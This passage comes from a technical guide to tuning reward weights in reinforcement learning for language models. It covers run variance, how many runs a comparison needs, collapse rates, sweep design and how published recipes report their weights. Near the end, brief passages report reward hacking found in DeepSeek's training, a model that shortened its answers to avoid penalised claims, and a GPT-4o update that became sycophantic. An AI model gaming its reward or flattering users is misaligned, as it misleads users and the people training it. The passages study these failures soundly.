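| Zheng and colleagues, 7B model | 3 | Programs correct at the first attempt | about 0.7 to 1.0 |

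These figures are uncertain because they come from so few runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation can be anywhere from 0.5 to 6.3 times an estimate from three runs, or from 0.6 to 2.9 times an estimate from five. For the Greek model, that range is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Ma and colleagues consider the difference between 0.7 and 0.8 consistent with supervised fine-tuning being steadier, but five runs are too few to distinguish those values. The two figures for supervised fine-tuning differ from each other far more than the figures for the two kinds of training differ within a single study.

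The spread also depends on what is measured. In the search experiment, it reached 2.8 points on a benchmark with only 125 questions. Every run answered the same questions, so this figure excludes the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which is a standard error of about 4 points on a test of that size.

In the programming experiment, the 32B model's overall success rate hardly varied between seeds, but the reasons for its failures varied more. With all tests, 49.0% of its attempts at hard problems failed because the program was wrong, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. With only the small tests, the figure was 37.5% ± 0.7. Failures from running out of time or memory rose from 8.7% ± 0.9 with all tests to 17.3% ± 1.3 with only the small ones.

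Replication supports both of these reward effects. The differences are about six and nine times their standard errors, even with only three runs at each setting. Overall success was 61.6% with all tests and 61.7% with the small ones, so a study that measured only overall success would have found no effect. Replication also supports Ma and colleagues' main comparison, in which their method beat the other reinforcement-learning method by 2.4 points, nearly five standard errors.

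Repeated runs in the programming and search experiments had a low spread, but the spread may be higher elsewhere. None of these runs was reported to have collapsed. A single collapse, like the one among the unpenalised runs in the length-penalty sweep, would have made the spread much larger.

### Repeating a run with the same seeds

Fixing the seed does not always reproduce a run. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared rewards that teach a model to state how confident it is. During one run of Gemma 4, a small model from Google, accuracy and the reward for correct formatting fell to zero within 60 steps. When they repeated the run with the same model and data seeds, the collapse did not recur.

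Small numerical differences can cause runs with the same reward weights to diverge. A graphics processor may add a long list of numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. Even a tiny discrepancy can change one sampled token, after which the two runs train on different text. Tan and colleagues did not trace the cause of the differences between their runs.

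Runs with identical code can also differ outside language models. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) studied world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions. Five of eight runs with identical code collapsed on one task, but none of the same eight seeds collapsed on another. One seed collapsed on one type of graphics processor but not on a newer type, although the comparison does not establish that the hardware was responsible.

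Tan and colleagues used the successful repeat of the Gemma run in their results. They also replaced several runs of another model, Qwen 2.5, in which stated confidence had settled near 0.1, apparently because the model treated a scale of 0 to 100 as a scale of 0 to 10. Most of the repeats did not have this problem. An appendix describes these replacements, which are reasonable if the aim is to compare how well successful runs are calibrated.

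Repeating collapsed runs and reporting only the final results would remove evidence of sensitivity to reward weights. Suppose training collapses 10% of the time at one weight and 50% of the time at another, and the developer repeats any collapsed run once. The chance of ending up with a normal-looking result is 99% at the first weight and 75% at the second. If the developer allows two repeats, the chance at the second weight rises to 87.5%. The final table would probably show two normal-looking models, even though a run is five times as likely to collapse at the second weight.

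Repeats can also show that a particular reward did not cause a failure. Tan and colleagues trained two Llama models with several different rewards, and training collapsed under all of them. They suspect the training algorithm, which would explain that pattern better than a fault in any one reward.

### Two runs of one reward for process diagrams

In the process-diagram study, Rombach and colleagues tested their equal-weight reward twice, using separate code to compute the same formula each time. For Llama without supervised fine-tuning, one run ended with a syntactic score of 0.839 and 39 valid outputs out of 105, and the other with a score of 0.664 and 88 valid outputs.

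The semantic-heavy run from the same starting model had five more valid outputs than one equal-weight run and 54 more than the other, so the apparent effect of the weights on validity depends almost entirely on which equal-weight run is the baseline. The weights did not cause the 49-output gap between the two equal-weight runs, but an undetected difference in their code could have contributed to it.

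The paper's significance tests do not remove this problem, because they account only for chance variation between test descriptions. They test whether two trained models would still differ on a new set of descriptions. Suppose the gap of 0.175 between the duplicate runs held on 30 descriptions for which both models gave valid outputs, and the difference had a standard deviation of 0.1 across descriptions. The gap would be almost ten times its standard error. The test would correctly show that the two models differ, but a reader who took it as a test of the reward would wrongly attribute the gap to a difference in reward formulas, even though both runs used the same one.

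Suppose such a test compares two equally good weights, the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, and test items contribute a standard error of 2 points to the difference between two models. A difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 × 2 = 3.9 points. The actual differences have a standard deviation of √(2 × 5² + 2²) = 7.3 points, so 59% of them count as significant instead of the intended 5%.

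Adding test items makes this worse. With 16 times as many items, the standard error from items falls to 0.5 points and 89% of comparisons are significant, because the test can detect smaller differences between models and any two training runs produce models that differ at least slightly. To compare two reward weights, the test has to treat each training run as one observation.

### How many runs a difference needs

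With n runs at each of two weights, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, Δ must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80%). Solving for n gives

n = 2 · (2.8 · σ / Δ)².

Verma uses this formula with σ = 5 points, the spread he measured between his own runs. The last column of the table gives his results, and the other columns give the formula's results for smaller spreads.

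| True difference | σ = 1 point | σ = 2.5 points | σ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 points | 2 | 11 | 44 |
| 2 points | 4 | 25 | about 99 |

The formula treats σ as known. A test that estimates σ from the same runs needs one or two more runs at each weight, which matters most for the smallest entries. Verma writes in a caption in his book that a 5-point gain is defensible with three runs, but this contradicts both his formula and the captioned table. If σ is 5 points, a test with three runs per weight would detect a true 5-point difference less than a quarter of the time.

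Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed, and so does doubling σ. The σ in the formula must be the spread between separate training runs. Verma points out that neither the variation between checkpoints of one run nor the margin of error due to test set size measures this. Reducing the spread sometimes takes less compute than adding runs. He reports that a version of his set-up with 4-bit weights had about a third of the spread, which cut the number of runs needed from 56 to about seven.

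Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the same formula with a 90% chance of detection and found that they would need about 11 runs per setting to detect a 6.3-point effect and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point one, more than they could run. By their estimate, σ could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the larger effect could require as few as three runs or as many as 400. A pilot of three runs can show that chance matters, but it is too small to determine how many runs an experiment needs.

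The compute required varies just as widely. At about 48 GPU-hours per run, as in the length-penalty sweep, 16 runs at each of two weights would take about 1,500 GPU-hours, and 99 at each would take about 9,500. One run of the 32B programming model took about 11,000 GPU-hours, so even 16 runs at each weight would have taken about 360,000 GPU-hours. However, that model's success rate varied so little between seeds that detecting a 5-point difference would have required only a few runs.

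### How many runs a collapse rate needs

The formula is meant for scores that cluster around an average. When some runs collapse and others don't, the average describes neither group, so the collapse rate is a better measure.

If each run collapses with probability p, the chance that n runs all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with seeing no collapses, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

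p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, none of which collapsed | Highest compatible collapse rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Three clean runs are therefore compatible with a weight that ruins most runs. Ten still allow a failure rate of about one in four.

A developer needs about 20 runs at each of two reward weights to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a collapse rate of 10% at one from 50% at the other, and somewhat more with an exact test. Distinguishing 10% from 20% would take about 200 runs at each weight.

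## How to design a sweep over reward weights

How a developer should distribute training runs across weights depends on the question. To locate a transition interval, they need many runs near the weights where behaviour changes. To choose a weight for practical use, they need repeated runs at the leading candidate, and most of the range matters less. To show that a result holds at other reasonable weights, they need to cover the values another team might plausibly pick. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) similarly separates experiments that aim to understand an algorithm from those that aim for its best performance.

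The developer should also decide which claim must hold across the sweep. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied one coefficient of its method from 0.1 to 2 on mathematics problems. Average accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 60.7%, compared with 37.5% and 51.2% for the two baselines. The claim that the method beats those baselines therefore holds at every coefficient tested, but the claim that it reaches about 60% holds only at the default of 1.

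### Units and normalisation

A weight can't be interpreted without knowing the units of its term. In the invoice example, a schema violation counts as 1 however many errors the output contains. If the developer counted errors instead, an output with five errors would lose five times as much at the same w₁. Similarly, a weight of 0.2 on length measured as a fraction of 200 tokens is the same as a weight of 0.001 per token.

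The developer should write down the exact reward formula before the first run, including whether the algorithm divides by a standard deviation, whether it does so over a group or a batch, and whether it does so before or after adding the terms. If the algorithm skips the division, even multiplying all the weights by the same factor changes their balance with the KL penalty. If there are several weights, the developer should also record what happens to the others when one changes. *OpenJarvis* (2026), which tunes AI systems for personal devices, varies four weights one at a time and states that it does not rescale the rest.

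The influence of a fixed weight can also change during training. *LEAD* notes that once responses have similar lengths, the length reward varies little within a group, while correctness often still varies on hard problems. A rough measure of a term's effective weight is w times the term's standard deviation within a group, divided by the total reward's standard deviation in that group. For the groups of eight discussed earlier, at w = 0.1, this measure is 1 when all eight answers are correct and 0.07 when four are, which matches the roughly fifteenfold difference in the penalty's influence.

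### Spacing and range

Weights should be spaced by a constant ratio, such as powers of two, which are a common choice, because moving from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles a penalty while moving from 1.0 to 1.1 raises it by only 10%. Weights spaced this way never reach zero, so the developer has to add zero separately, ideally with one or two tiny weights if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation.

Outputs sampled from the untrained model can suggest where to centre the range. In the invoice example, the flawed answer and the empty object receive the same reward at w₁ = 0.902, so a sensible first sweep runs from about an eighth of that weight to eight times it. Patterson and colleagues advise extending the range if the best result is at its edge, and adding intermediate values if performance changes sharply between neighbouring values.

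Sweeps used to support claims of robustness differ greatly in range. *Training Diffusion Language Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2026) tested five evenly spaced learning rates, the highest only 2.3 times the lowest, and found performance largely unchanged. This supports robustness only to small adjustments. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raised each of two constraint weights from the default of 1 to 100, and no score moved by more than 3.3 points. This is a severe test of high weights, but it included no values below 1 or between 1 and 100. *In-Context VLA* (2026), which trained a model to control robots, swept β widely enough to find where accuracy got worse. Accuracy was fairly flat between 0.005 and 0.02 and declined on both sides of that range.

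### What to record

Total reward is a poor basis for comparing runs with different weights, because the weight w is part of its formula. The developer should record each reward term before weighting, along with measures that are not part of the reward.

| Measure | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Each reward term, unweighted | One easy term accounts for the rise in total reward |
| Share of valid outputs | The penalty has too little effect on format |
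| Task accuracy, counting invalid outputs as failures | Average quality looks high only because failures drop out |
| Mean length and its spread | Responses are shortening before accuracy falls |
| Rate of refusals or empty outputs | The model has learned to avoid the task |
| Diversity, such as the share of distinct outputs | The model repeats one template |
| KL divergence from the starting model | Runs with similar scores have drifted by different amounts |

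Every run needs these figures at the same checkpoints, including the last. Verma describes a case where reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In such cases, his book recommends checking the separate reward components and auditing the model's behaviour.

Choosing a setting by an easily computed proxy for task performance, such as validation loss, can lead to the wrong choice. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They varied the learning rate and β together for five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The setting with the lowest validation loss performed, on average, roughly halfway between the best and the worst.

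The best setting also differed across their benchmarks. For the four-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate on a group of fixed tests, mostly of reasoning and knowledge, was five times the best rate on the chat benchmarks. The developer should therefore name the main measure before the sweep, because a long list of measures offers many chances to find one that supports a preferred weight.

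A developer also has to define collapse before seeing the results. Lee and colleagues based their numerical criterion on preliminary observations, which is reasonable if the final count excludes the pilot runs. For the invoice task, the developer might count a run as collapsed if more than half of its outputs are empty objects at each of the last three checkpoints.

Failed runs have to stay in the results. Patterson and colleagues describe a simple simulated task in which about 5% of runs perform very badly, so a set of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of these failures. They also warn against using the interquartile mean when an experiment should measure rare failures, because it discards the best and worst quarters of the runs.

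### Weights that interact

A transition in one weight can move when another weight changes. In the invoice example, the flawed answer earns 1 − w₁ − 0.5w₂ and the empty object earns −0.01w₂, so they tie at

w₁ = 1 − 0.49w₂.

Raising the length weight w₂ from 0.2 to 1 lowers the tie from w₁ = 0.902 to 0.51, so a schema weight of 0.7 would then be above the tie, on the wrong side. The two weights interact because both penalties fall mainly on full answers. Weights can also interact if a change in one behaviour alters how often another penalty applies. To check for either kind of interaction, the developer can rerun the two values of w₁ on either side of the transition, once with w₂ halved and once with it doubled. If the transition shifts in these four runs, a full grid over both weights is worth running.

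Training settings add more possible interactions than anyone can test. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts 12 or more interacting choices in a standard PPO pipeline, including the KL coefficient, the clipping range and the reward scale. To measure the effect of w alone, the developer must keep these settings fixed at every weight. To find the best model, the developer should tune the learning rate for each serious candidate. This matters most if the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation, because a larger w then also makes the updates larger. If β changes, the developer should run a new sweep around the transition, because β affects where the transition occurs and how wide it is.

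Tuning settings one at a time takes fewer runs than tuning them jointly, but it can miss good combinations. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) chose a learning rate with β fixed at 0.2, then varied β at that learning rate and found that 0.2 worked best. The differences between β values were modest, and the learning rate had been chosen for β = 0.2, so another combination of learning rate and β might have done as well or better.

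A change of model or data can undo the tuning. When Mahadik and colleagues switched to another preference dataset, the setting that had been best on the original data became the worst of the nine shared settings for their two largest models. This evidence is indirect, because they used DPO, which has no reward weights, and trained each setting with only one seed. Still, it suggests that a weight from someone else's recipe is only a starting point for a new sweep.

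### Grid, random and adaptive search

Grid search tests values fixed in advance, random search samples values from a range, and adaptive search uses earlier results to choose the next values. Most comparisons of these methods measure how well they find the highest score, which is a different task from locating a transition.

Mahadik and colleagues compared random search with four adaptive methods by simulating searches on surfaces fitted to their completed runs. With compute for roughly 16 full runs, CQR, the most consistent adaptive method, beat random search on all four types of fitted surface, by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations of a benchmark's scores across settings. No method was detectably better than random search with compute for about two runs, because the budget usually ran out before the adaptive methods began to adapt.

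Some adaptive methods save compute by stopping runs that look poor early. In the same study, the ranking of settings after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. This may be good enough for DPO, but early stopping is risky when searching for collapse, since the length-penalty sweep still looked flat a third of the way through training.

Random search suits problems with many settings and little prior knowledge. A random search in *LLMZero* (2026) varied nine settings at once, including the learning rate, the KL coefficient and the number of training epochs, over eight runs of a question-answering task. Such runs may find a good configuration, but comparing any two of them doesn't isolate the effect of one setting.

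For one or two reward weights, it is usually better to run a coarse grid and then do repeated runs around the apparent transition. This is a simple adaptive search for the steepest change rather than the highest score. Repeatedly halving the interval with one run per step would use fewer runs, but a single unlucky collapse could send the search into the wrong half.

### Measuring the need to retune

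Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, treat sensitivity as the share of performance that depends on tuning separately for each task. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Run every setting many times on every task and average the results.
2. Rescale the averages on each task so that the 5th percentile of all observed performance becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1.
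3. Take the best score on each task and average these scores over the tasks. Separately, find the single setting with the highest average score over all tasks.
4. Subtract the single setting's average from the average of the separately tuned scores.

Here is an invented example with one reward weight and two tasks.

| w | Invoices | Contracts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
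| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

Tuning the weight separately for each task gives a score of 0.9 on both, and the best single weight averages 0.8, so the sensitivity is 0.1. If both tasks instead scored 0, 1 and 0 at the three weights, the sensitivity would be zero, even though halving or doubling the best weight would reduce the score from 1 to 0. The measure therefore shows whether the weight has to change from task to task, but not how sharply behaviour responds to it on any one task.

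Adkins and colleagues applied the method to PPO on five simulated robot-movement tasks, with 625 hyperparameter settings and 200 runs per setting on each task. All three ways of normalising advantages that they tried improved the tuned score but also increased sensitivity. None was GRPO's group normalisation, so the result may not carry over to GRPO. They also define *effective hyperparameter dimensionality*, the smallest number of hyperparameters that a developer must retune for each task to reach 95% of the score achieved by tuning all of them separately for each task.

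Adkins and colleagues' method would need changes for a study of collapse. They excluded settings in which more than 10% of runs diverged and, for the remaining settings, averaged only the runs that survived, which would remove the failures of interest. They also averaged performance over the whole of training, which understates a late collapse, so the score at the last checkpoint would be a better choice.

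Too few runs would also inflate the result. Suppose that w has no effect and a developer tests eight weights once each on four tasks. If the standard deviation between runs is σ on every task, the best of the eight scores on each task is on average 1.42σ too high. Averaging over four tasks halves the noise, so the best single weight's average score is only 0.71σ too high. The formula then gives a sensitivity of 0.71σ instead of zero.

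No published study appears to have applied this measure to language models. The most similar measure is Mahadik and colleagues' "regret", the performance lost by reusing a setting from another model or dataset, divided by the performance gap between the best and worst settings.

Other summaries can also mislead. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of control tasks and Atari games, ranks settings by the absolute value of their rank correlation with performance, scaled so that the shares add up to 1. If performance peaks sharply in the middle of a setting's range, the correlation can be near zero, and the shares add up to 1 even if no setting matters much. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) uses regression on the logarithm of each setting and rightly limits its conclusions to the ranges it sampled. For a single reward weight, a plot with one point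 per run is more informative than any of these numbers.

### A plan for 24 runs

Suppose a developer can do 24 runs on the invoice task. The results below are invented. The main measure is the share of fields that are correct, and a run counts as collapsed under the definition above. The developer decides in advance to use half the lowest weight at which any run collapses.

The first eight runs scan the range with one run per weight.

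| w₁ | Empty objects | Schema violations | Fields correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30% | 80% |
| 0.125 | 1% | 12% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 8% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 6% | 81% |
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 78% |
| 2 | 96% | 0% | 3% |
| 4 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 8 | 99% | 0% | 1% |

This looks like an abrupt switch between weights of 1 and 2. The next 12 runs test four weights around the switch, each about 1.4 times the previous one, with three new seeds per weight.

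| w₁ | Empty objects in each run | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2%, 3%, 4% | 0 of 3 |
| 1 | 4%, 6%, 97% | 1 of 3 |
| 1.4 | 8%, 95%, 97% | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | 96%, 97%, 98% | 3 of 3 |

The repeats show that there is no single weight at which the outcome switches. Every run ends near one extreme or the other, and the weight changes how often training fails.

**Slope.** The collapse rate rises by about 33 percentage points each time w₁ is multiplied by √2, so a straight line fitted to the results has a slope of 67 points per doubling. Treating the 12 runs as separate observations gives a rough 95% interval of 25 to 109 points. An exact test avoids assuming a straight line. If the weight had no effect, the six collapses would fall at random among the 12 runs, and a trend at least this strong in either direction would appear about 2% of the time.

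On the fitted line, the collapse rate rises from 10% to 90% between about w₁ = 0.8 and w₁ = 1.8, passing 50% at 1.2. This transition interval spans 1.2 doublings of w₁, but slopes at the two ends of the 95% interval would give 0.7 and 3.2 doublings. The data show that a transition exists in this region much more clearly than they show its width.

One collapse in three runs at w₁ = 1 is compatible with a true collapse rate of about 1% to 91%. The developer follows the rule set in advance and chooses w₁ = 0.5, then does the last four runs at that weight, with new seeds and with invoices that were not used to make the choice. These runs get 78%, 79%, 81% and 82% of fields correct, for a mean of 80% and a 95% interval of about 77% to 83%. None of the four collapses, but that is still compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

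The developer chose w₁ = 0.5 partly because the three runs at 0.7 were clean, so those runs are not independent evidence about collapse at 0.5. If a lower weight never makes collapse more likely, including them would lower the limit at 0.5 to 35%, but that figure would not account for how the developer chose the weight.

The plan has other gaps. The scan could miss a problem confined to a narrow range, such as between 0.125 and 0.25. It also doesn't show how violations fall from 30% to 12% between zero and 0.125. Accuracy in the last four runs has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the one-point accuracy gap in the scan gives no reason to prefer 0.125 to 0.5. The 24 runs also can't show whether the model would collapse with further training, or how a different learning rate, length weight or model would affect the results.

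A developer who cares mainly about the reliability of the chosen weight could skip the 12 repeats and make 16 final runs instead of four. If all 16 were clean, the upper limit on the collapse rate would fall to 17%. However, the developer would know much less about how close the weight is to the transition, and might choose a worse weight.

### Choosing and testing on different runs

The highest score in a sweep is usually above the true mean for the weight that produced it. If eight weights are equally good and the standard deviation between runs is 1.8 points, the best of eight runs, one per weight, will exceed the true mean by 2.6 points on average. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, as in the Greek fine-tuning experiment, the excess would be 6.3 points. Testing more weights raises the expected maximum, even if none of them improves the model.

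New seeds remove this bias from the estimate for the chosen weight. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that the best-looking settings can depend strongly on the seeds used for tuning, and recommended separate seeds for tuning and testing. The final evaluation also needs new questions, because a weight may score best partly because it happens to suit the selection questions, and new seeds would not remove that advantage. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) similarly recommends that evaluation ideally use different environments from training.

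Fresh runs do not show that the developer chose the best weight. Patterson and colleagues note that a large final test can give a precise score for a setting that scored highest in the first stage by luck. They suggest repeatedly resampling the completed runs at every weight and picking the highest-scoring weight each time, to see how much the top score varies. This needs several runs at each weight (they mention ten), so it would not work on the single-run scan above.

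Selecting individual runs, rather than weights, for their smooth learning curves would remove the unstable runs that a sensitivity sweep is meant to find. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) ran large sweeps with GRPO and PPO and put the runs with high reward gains and smooth learning curves in its main figure. This selection suits the paper's comparison with a theoretical maximum, and the appendix includes the other runs.

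If the claim is that one method beats another, both need the same tuning effort. A method that gets the best of eight weights has an advantage over a baseline with one default weight, even if the two methods are equally good. Patterson and colleagues recommend, at a minimum, testing the same number of settings for each, and taking extra care with the baseline, because researchers usually know their own method much better.

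## What developers and papers report about their weights

No published survey appears to cover how papers on reinforcement learning for language models report their reward weights. The closest is *Position* (2024), which covers reinforcement learning in general. Of the 144 non-theoretical papers it reviewed from NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, 131 compared methods on benchmarks but only 73 contained an ablation study. It counts any experiment on how hyperparameters or parts of an algorithm affect performance as an ablation study, so the share of papers that varied a reward weight is probably much lower.

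*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, reports that format rewards typically give 1 for correct formatting and either 0 or −1 for anything else. The gap between the rewards for correct and incorrect formatting is therefore twice as large in some recipes as in others.

### Twelve recipes that state their weights

The table below lists 12 recipes from 2025 and 2026 that state at least some of their reward weights. They cover a range of tasks but exclude developers who keep all their weights private. They are not a random sample, so any counts apply only to these 12.

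*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models. *R1-Searcher* (2025) and *Lucy* (2025) describe models trained to search for information, *FEVO* (2025) describes models trained on finance, and *CEC-Zero* (2025) describes models trained to correct wrong characters in text. *CLR-voyance* (2026) is about decisions on hospital patients, *ConRub-Med* (2026) is about open-ended medical questions, and *Read Before You Use* (2026) is about the use of stored visual information. In *C-MORAL* (2026), Gao, Jeon and colleagues trained models to modify molecules for drug design. In *Two is better than one* (2026), Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues trained mathematics models without an answer key. They rewarded answers that matched the model's other answers and that it gave with confidence. The last two sources are Hu and Wu's work on a recipe-writing model and the mathematics experiment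 by Liu and colleagues.

| Recipe | Reward | Stated weights or values |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Accuracy + format, later also language consistency | Accuracy and format equal; language added directly |
| *R1-Searcher* | Retrieval + format, then answer + format | Format earns 0.5 or 0, then 0 or −2 |
| *FEVO* | Format and answer combined, plus language | −2 for bad format, −1.5 for a wrong answer, 2 for a correct one; −0.5 for mixed languages |
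| *Lucy* | Logarithm of a weighted sum; zero if the answer is wrong | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.0 |
| *CEC-Zero* | Rewards generated without labelled data | Reward weight of 0.5 |
| Hu and Wu | Sum of five terms | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Correctness + length | 1 and 1 by default |
| Gao and colleagues | Scores for several molecular properties | 1 for every property |
| Joarder and colleagues | Agreement + confidence | 0.5 and 0.5, with 0.1 for format |
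| *CLR-voyance* | Rubric + format + tags | 1 each |
| *ConRub-Med* | Average credit over criteria − length penalty | Length 1 |
| *Read Before You Use* | Correctness − length penalty | Penalty of up to 0.5 |

Five of the 12 give their main terms equal weight: *DeepSeek-R1*, *CLR-voyance*, and the recipes of Liu et al., Gao et al. and Joarder et al. Equal weights aren't necessarily neutral, because a term's influence also depends on its range. In *CLR-voyance*, correct formatting earns 1, as much as a perfect score on the medical rubric.

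A weight of 1 can also be severe. *ConRub-Med* gives a response +1 for each criterion it gets right, 0 for each it leaves out and −1 for each it gets wrong, then averages these credits. Its length penalty rises from 0 at 6,144 tokens to 1 at 8,192. A response that meets every criterion but reaches the token limit therefore scores zero, the same as a short response that addresses none of them.

*Read Before You Use* reports one coefficient for its length penalty, but the penalty per extra word depends on the length of the reference answer. The penalty starts at twice that length and reaches its maximum at four times that length. Within that range, each extra word adds 0.05 to the penalty if the reference answer has five words, but only 0.005 if it has 50.

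Reward values can also look more different than they are. Group normalisation cancels any constant added to every reward and any common positive multiplier. With this normalisation, the values of −2, −1.5 and 2 in *FEVO* are equivalent to 0, 0.125 and 1, so correct formatting alone earns an eighth of what a correct answer earns. In *R1-Searcher*, the gap between good and bad formatting grows from 0.5 to 2 between the two stages of training. The format reward also appears to turn into a penalty, but that makes no difference under an algorithm that subtracts an average.

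The five weights in *Lucy* are hard to compare because the reward is the logarithm of the weighted sum of its terms. If the formula is log(1 + sum), a formatting term worth 0.2 adds 0.18 to the reward when it is the only term, but only 0.05 if the search-efficiency term already contributes 3.

Hu and Wu list a weight of 0.1 for length, but their length term is already −0.1 for an unsuitable length, so multiplying the two gives a penalty of 0.01. They also report a maximum total reward of 3.2, although the maximum under their printed weights is 2.9.

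The KL coefficient β also does not show by itself how closely a run stays to its starting model. DeepSeek used β = 0.001 to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that skips supervised fine-tuning, but replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore applied only to drift since the last replacement. If each 400-step stage reached its best policy, it would multiply the previous reference model's probabilities by exp(reward/β) and normalize them. Over 10,400 steps, the 26 stages would together produce the best policy for a fixed reference model and a β of about 0.00004. Real training probably moves the model much less than this.

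### Sweeps, repeat runs and failures

Four of the recipes allow a closer comparison of what their developers tested.

| Recipe | Reward weights tested | Runs per setting | Failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Wu | Three terms removed, one at a time | 3 | Much less valid JSON without the reward for it |
| Liu and colleagues | Length weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 | 5 for tool calling | No correct formatting without division by the standard deviation; occasional failure to converge without GDPO's batch step |
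| Gao and colleagues | None | Not stated | Lower success when the reward added the scores |
| Joarder and colleagues | Each reward alone, and both equally weighted | 1 | Collapse in all three cases without an extra stabiliser |

Only Liu and colleagues tested intermediate values of a weight. Joarder and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the balance between their two rewards and ran each configuration once. They did vary the coefficient of their proposed stabiliser, which penalises changes to the 2% of tokens that most reduce the variety of outputs. Training was stable at 0.0005, 0.05 and 0.1 but collapsed without the stabiliser, so any transition from collapse to stability lies below 0.0005.

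Their experiments nevertheless include a very coarse sweep of the reward weights, because training on each reward alone gives the two endpoints. Without the stabiliser, the GSM8K accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on agreement fell from 71.8% to 0% between steps 120 and 140. With only the confidence reward, accuracy peaked around steps 40 to 60 and then declined. With equal weights, accuracy fell later, from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260.

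Combining the rewards therefore seems to delay collapse, but a 2:1 ratio might have delayed it further or made it come sooner. The size of the updates may also matter. If the two normalised rewards are uncorrelated, giving each a weight of 0.5 produces advantages 0.71 times as large as those from a single reward with a weight of 1, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger.

In their main method, Gao and colleagues take the geometric mean of the property scores instead of choosing weights. This still weights the scores equally, because the logarithm of a geometric mean is an equally weighted average of their logarithms. Before reinforcement learning, their model improved the required properties while preserving the others for 33.7% of molecules. Adding the scores reduced this share to 24.2% with GRPO and 9.5% with GDPO, while taking their geometric mean raised it from 33.7% to 39.7%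 with GRPO.

They conclude that a sum encourages the model to sacrifice hard properties to improve easy ones. However, they did not try unequal weights, which might have worked. Differences in scale could explain the GRPO result, because a later experiment added the step that puts all scores on a common scale. But GDPO did even worse, although it divides each score by its own standard deviation.

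Some papers report the range they searched but not the results. *CEC-Zero* lists candidate reward weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, a final choice of 0.5, and three seeds. The same table gives three values for each of ten settings, which would make 59,049 combinations, but it does not show which ones the developers ran or how they scored. Two of the final values, a learning rate and a consensus threshold, are not among the listed candidates, so the search was evidently not a simple grid.

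Main results may also come from more runs than the experiments that test sensitivity. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) used three training seeds for its main comparison, and its eight-billion-parameter model gained 4.67, 6.33 and 6.75 points. Its ablation study reused the run with the smallest gain and tested each of the other conditions once. The three gains have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so differences of about a point between ablation conditions could easily be due to chance.

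Reporting a failure can explain why a recipe contains a rule that readers might otherwise remove as unimportant. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) trained models to write long answers without unsupported claims. In early runs that rewarded only factual accuracy, one model's responses became much shorter within a few steps, because writing less was the safest way to avoid unsupported sentences. The developers then added a fixed penalty for very short answers.

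### What developers disclose about released models

*DeepSeek-R1* describes two reward terms that changed the behaviour of a publicly released model. The first was the share of words in the target language, which DeepSeek added to stop the model from mixing languages in its reasoning. Ablation experiments showed that this term slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read. The second came from models trained to predict human preferences. DeepSeek used it only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement-learning stage, after finding that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

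These disclosures are useful, but they don't show how the model's behavior changes as either weight varies. For example, 400 steps may be safe at the weight DeepSeek used, but that doesn't show whether 800 steps would be safe at half the weight.

In May 2025, OpenAI explained why an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, had made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI believed that a new reward signal based on user feedback had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update included other changes, and OpenAI described the new signal as one of several contributors.

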